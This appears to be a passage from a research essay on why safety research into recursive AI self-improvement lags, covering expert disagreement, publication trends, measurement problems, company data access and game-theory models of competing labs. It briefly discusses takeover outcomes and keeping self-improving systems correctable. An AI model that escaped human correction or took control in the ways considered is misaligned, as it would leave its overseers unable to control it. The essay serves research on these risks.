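Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, sees a more basic gap. He argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that people lack clear frameworks even for thinking about what recursive self-improvement would lead to. In October 2026, at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, he joined a working group to list the conditions under which going ahead with it would make sense. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The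 others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing security holes in computer networks to making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes.

Conitzer thinks they disagreed because they were picturing different outcomes. Some imagined a much stronger version of today's AI, which would mostly stay inside computers. Others imagined AI that runs factories and robots but still reasons in terms people can follow. In a third outcome, the AI understands the world in ways people can't grasp, and asking people for feedback would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. Better network security would help a lot with the first outcome but very little with the third.

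His evidence comes from one event where nearly everyone was already sceptical, and his claim needs a qualification. Researchers have frameworks for following a fault from one version to the next, such as those Gong and colleagues propose, but they have no agreed way to decide whether to start the process at all.

### Explanations that have weakened

For most of the time since Good wrote about the intelligence explosion, researchers had no self-improving system worth testing. That was a good explanation for the lack of research until about 2024. The first search by Chen and colleagues found fewer than ten papers a quarter on self-improvement in early 2024, and about 500 in the second quarter of 2026. Almost anyone can now run simple experiments. As an ordinary user, Conitzer asked an AI model to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. It did so from a single prompt, and when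 he asked for improvements, it tried several and tested the results, all without human help. The language model it produced was poor.

Safety's share of research fell once such systems existed. If the lack of systems to study had been the main obstacle, safety research should have grown at least as fast as the rest. Some delay is natural, since researchers can't study an agent's faults until it has been built, so the next year or two will be a better test of this explanation.

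Engineers in regulated industries mostly avoided the problem by freezing their designs, which is why safety engineers did little work on systems that rewrite themselves. This is still the reason in aviation. It explains little about how much AI researchers studied the problem, because they never had to freeze their designs.

Others thought it was too early to work on the problem. GiveWell judged in 2015 that the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away. It worried that early work would be redundant, because other people would do the most important research once the danger was closer and easier to understand. The worry was reasonable, and the logic-based work from that period still doesn't apply to the models that companies train. But GiveWell also noted that a mature research effort could take years to build and might be needed well before advanced AI arrived. That point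 looks stronger now that AI does a quarter of Anthropic's research with only high-level supervision.

Some researchers still consider it too early to focus on safety. In April 2026 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, held a Workshop on AI with Recursive Self-Improvement, whose *Accepted Papers* page lists 110 papers. The workshop's home page includes principled methods and evaluations among the things the field lacks. The magazine Foom reported that safety got little mention in the workshop's proposal or on its website. Mingchen Zhuge, the workshop's main contact, told the magazine that safety research would be very welcome, but that the field was at an early stage and the organisers wanted to encourage many kinds of method. David Krueger, who co-wrote the interview study, objected to the research itself. He called it "unconscionable" that such work is happening, and complained that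 researchers treat it like an obscure mathematics problem. The workshop suggests that recursive self-improvement is losing its stigma as a research subject without safety becoming central to it.

The belief that the problem is insoluble probably discourages few researchers today. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, 52 of 53 experts named at least one area of safety research as both important and open to progress with modest funding. This is weak evidence about self-improvement in particular, because the survey covered AI safety in general. Only about one in ten of those invited responded, and people who think the work is hopeless are less likely to fill in a questionnaire about it.

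### Explanations that still hold

The expertise is still scattered across fields. Control engineers know how a self-adjusting gain can drift, logicians know why an agent can't easily approve its successor's proofs, and security researchers know how to keep a log out of an agent's reach. Few people know all three. There are some signs of improvement. Gong and colleagues draw on evolutionary computing, continual learning and the safe control of robots. Conitzer recalls a 2017 meeting at which people from industry, academic researchers and futurists formed three distinct groups, and he finds it harder to sort people that way now. The divide between companies and universities seems more persistent. Some people interviewed by Field and colleagues thought that believers in rapid progress tend to leave universities for companies, which would widen the divide.

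Success is also hard to measure, and this affects what researchers choose to study. Chen and colleagues suggest that papers cluster where a computer can easily check the results, as in coding and mathematics. They also describe how quickly researchers take up a method that is easy to copy and score. One such method is on-policy self-distillation, in which a model typically learns from a copy of itself that has more information. The subject barely existed 18 months before their survey, which found 56 papers on it, compared with 60 on foundations, limits and safety combined.

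Human control has no such score. One interviewee said that the more precisely people define a danger threshold, the further it gets from the risk they care about. A limit on a coding benchmark score is easy to check, but a system might exceed it and be harmless, or become dangerous without reaching it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index report* (2026) finds that measurements of AI in general, including its safety, are becoming less reliable. Researchers can still measure particular faults well, for example by counting how many of 30 programs skip a security check. It is hardest to measure the broader question of whether people could still correct the system after many updates.

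Companies hold the most relevant data. Chen and colleagues warn that outsiders can see only the self-improvement work that companies choose to publish. Researchers from Google DeepMind contributed to 107 of the safety papers at the three conferences, those from OpenAI to 74 and those from Anthropic to 51. But to study how a fault spreads through a company's models, an outsider would also need the rejected updates, the old versions and the logs. Access may get worse. Of the 20 interviewees with a clear view on what companies would do with models that can speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use and only four expected a public release.

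### Competition

Commercial pressure makes all of this harder to fix. Singapore AISI reports that revenue from the most advanced models grew by more than 400% in a year. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that holding a model back is expensive for companies that have to raise another $20 billion every year.

Conitzer treats the decision as a game between two companies, each of which can start recursive self-improvement or hold back. Starting brings a company a benefit of 1. Each company that starts also causes expected damage *r* to both of them. If the damage adds up, a company's result is:

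| | The other company starts | The other company holds back |
|---|---|---|
| This company starts | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| This company holds back | −*r* | 0 |

Starting changes a company's result by 1 − *r*, whatever the other company does. If *r* is below 1, each company does better by starting. But when both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*, which is a loss if *r* is above ½. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma when *r* is between ½ and 1, because each company's best choice is to start, yet both end up worse off than if neither had. At *r* = ¾, both start and each loses ½. If *r* is below ½, both gain by starting. If *r* is above 1, a company that starts loses more than it gains and also harms the other company. With five companies, each would get 1 − 5*r* if all of them started, so the dilemma would cover every *r* from 0.2 to 1.

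However, a second company may add no risk by starting. This is the case if recursive self-improvement is either always disastrous or always harmless, and nobody knows which. Each company then gets 1 − *r* if both start. When *r* is above 1, a company should hold back if it expects the other to hold back. If it expects the other to start, it should start too, because it faces the same risk either way and gets the benefit only by starting. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere between the two models.

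Conitzer compares the Stag Hunt to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one tenant is going to light candles, the other can't protect the house by going without. Habit might lead them into this situation if they had always burned tiny candles safely and then found that the shops sold only huge ones. Conitzer suspects that something similar is happening in AI, where everyone is used to pushing ahead. He thinks it should be possible to agree on the safer course. In practice there may be no single moment when a company "starts" on the riskier one, but he notes that people could create such a moment by defining a clear red line.

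The game also suggests why companies would spend too little on research into control, although Conitzer doesn't use it this way. Suppose the damage adds up, both companies are going to start, and a research project would lower *r* by 0.1 for everyone. Each company would save 0.2. If the project cost 0.3, neither company would fund it alone, even though together they would save 0.4. The public would benefit as well, but neither company would count that benefit. Governments and charities could fund such research, but they would need the companies' data to do much of it.

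In the Stag Hunt, research could also help companies to trust each other. If the other company starts with probability *q*, holding back gives −*qr* on average and starting gives 1 − *r*. Holding back is therefore better when

*q* < 1 − 1/*r*

At *r* = 3/2, a company should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will start is below one in three. At *r* = 10, it should hold back if it thinks that chance is below nine in ten. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed their employees' statement, which suggests that each might hold back if it could be sure the other would too. A reliable way to check a rival's training runs could give them that assurance, but Chen and colleagues found almost nobody researching this.
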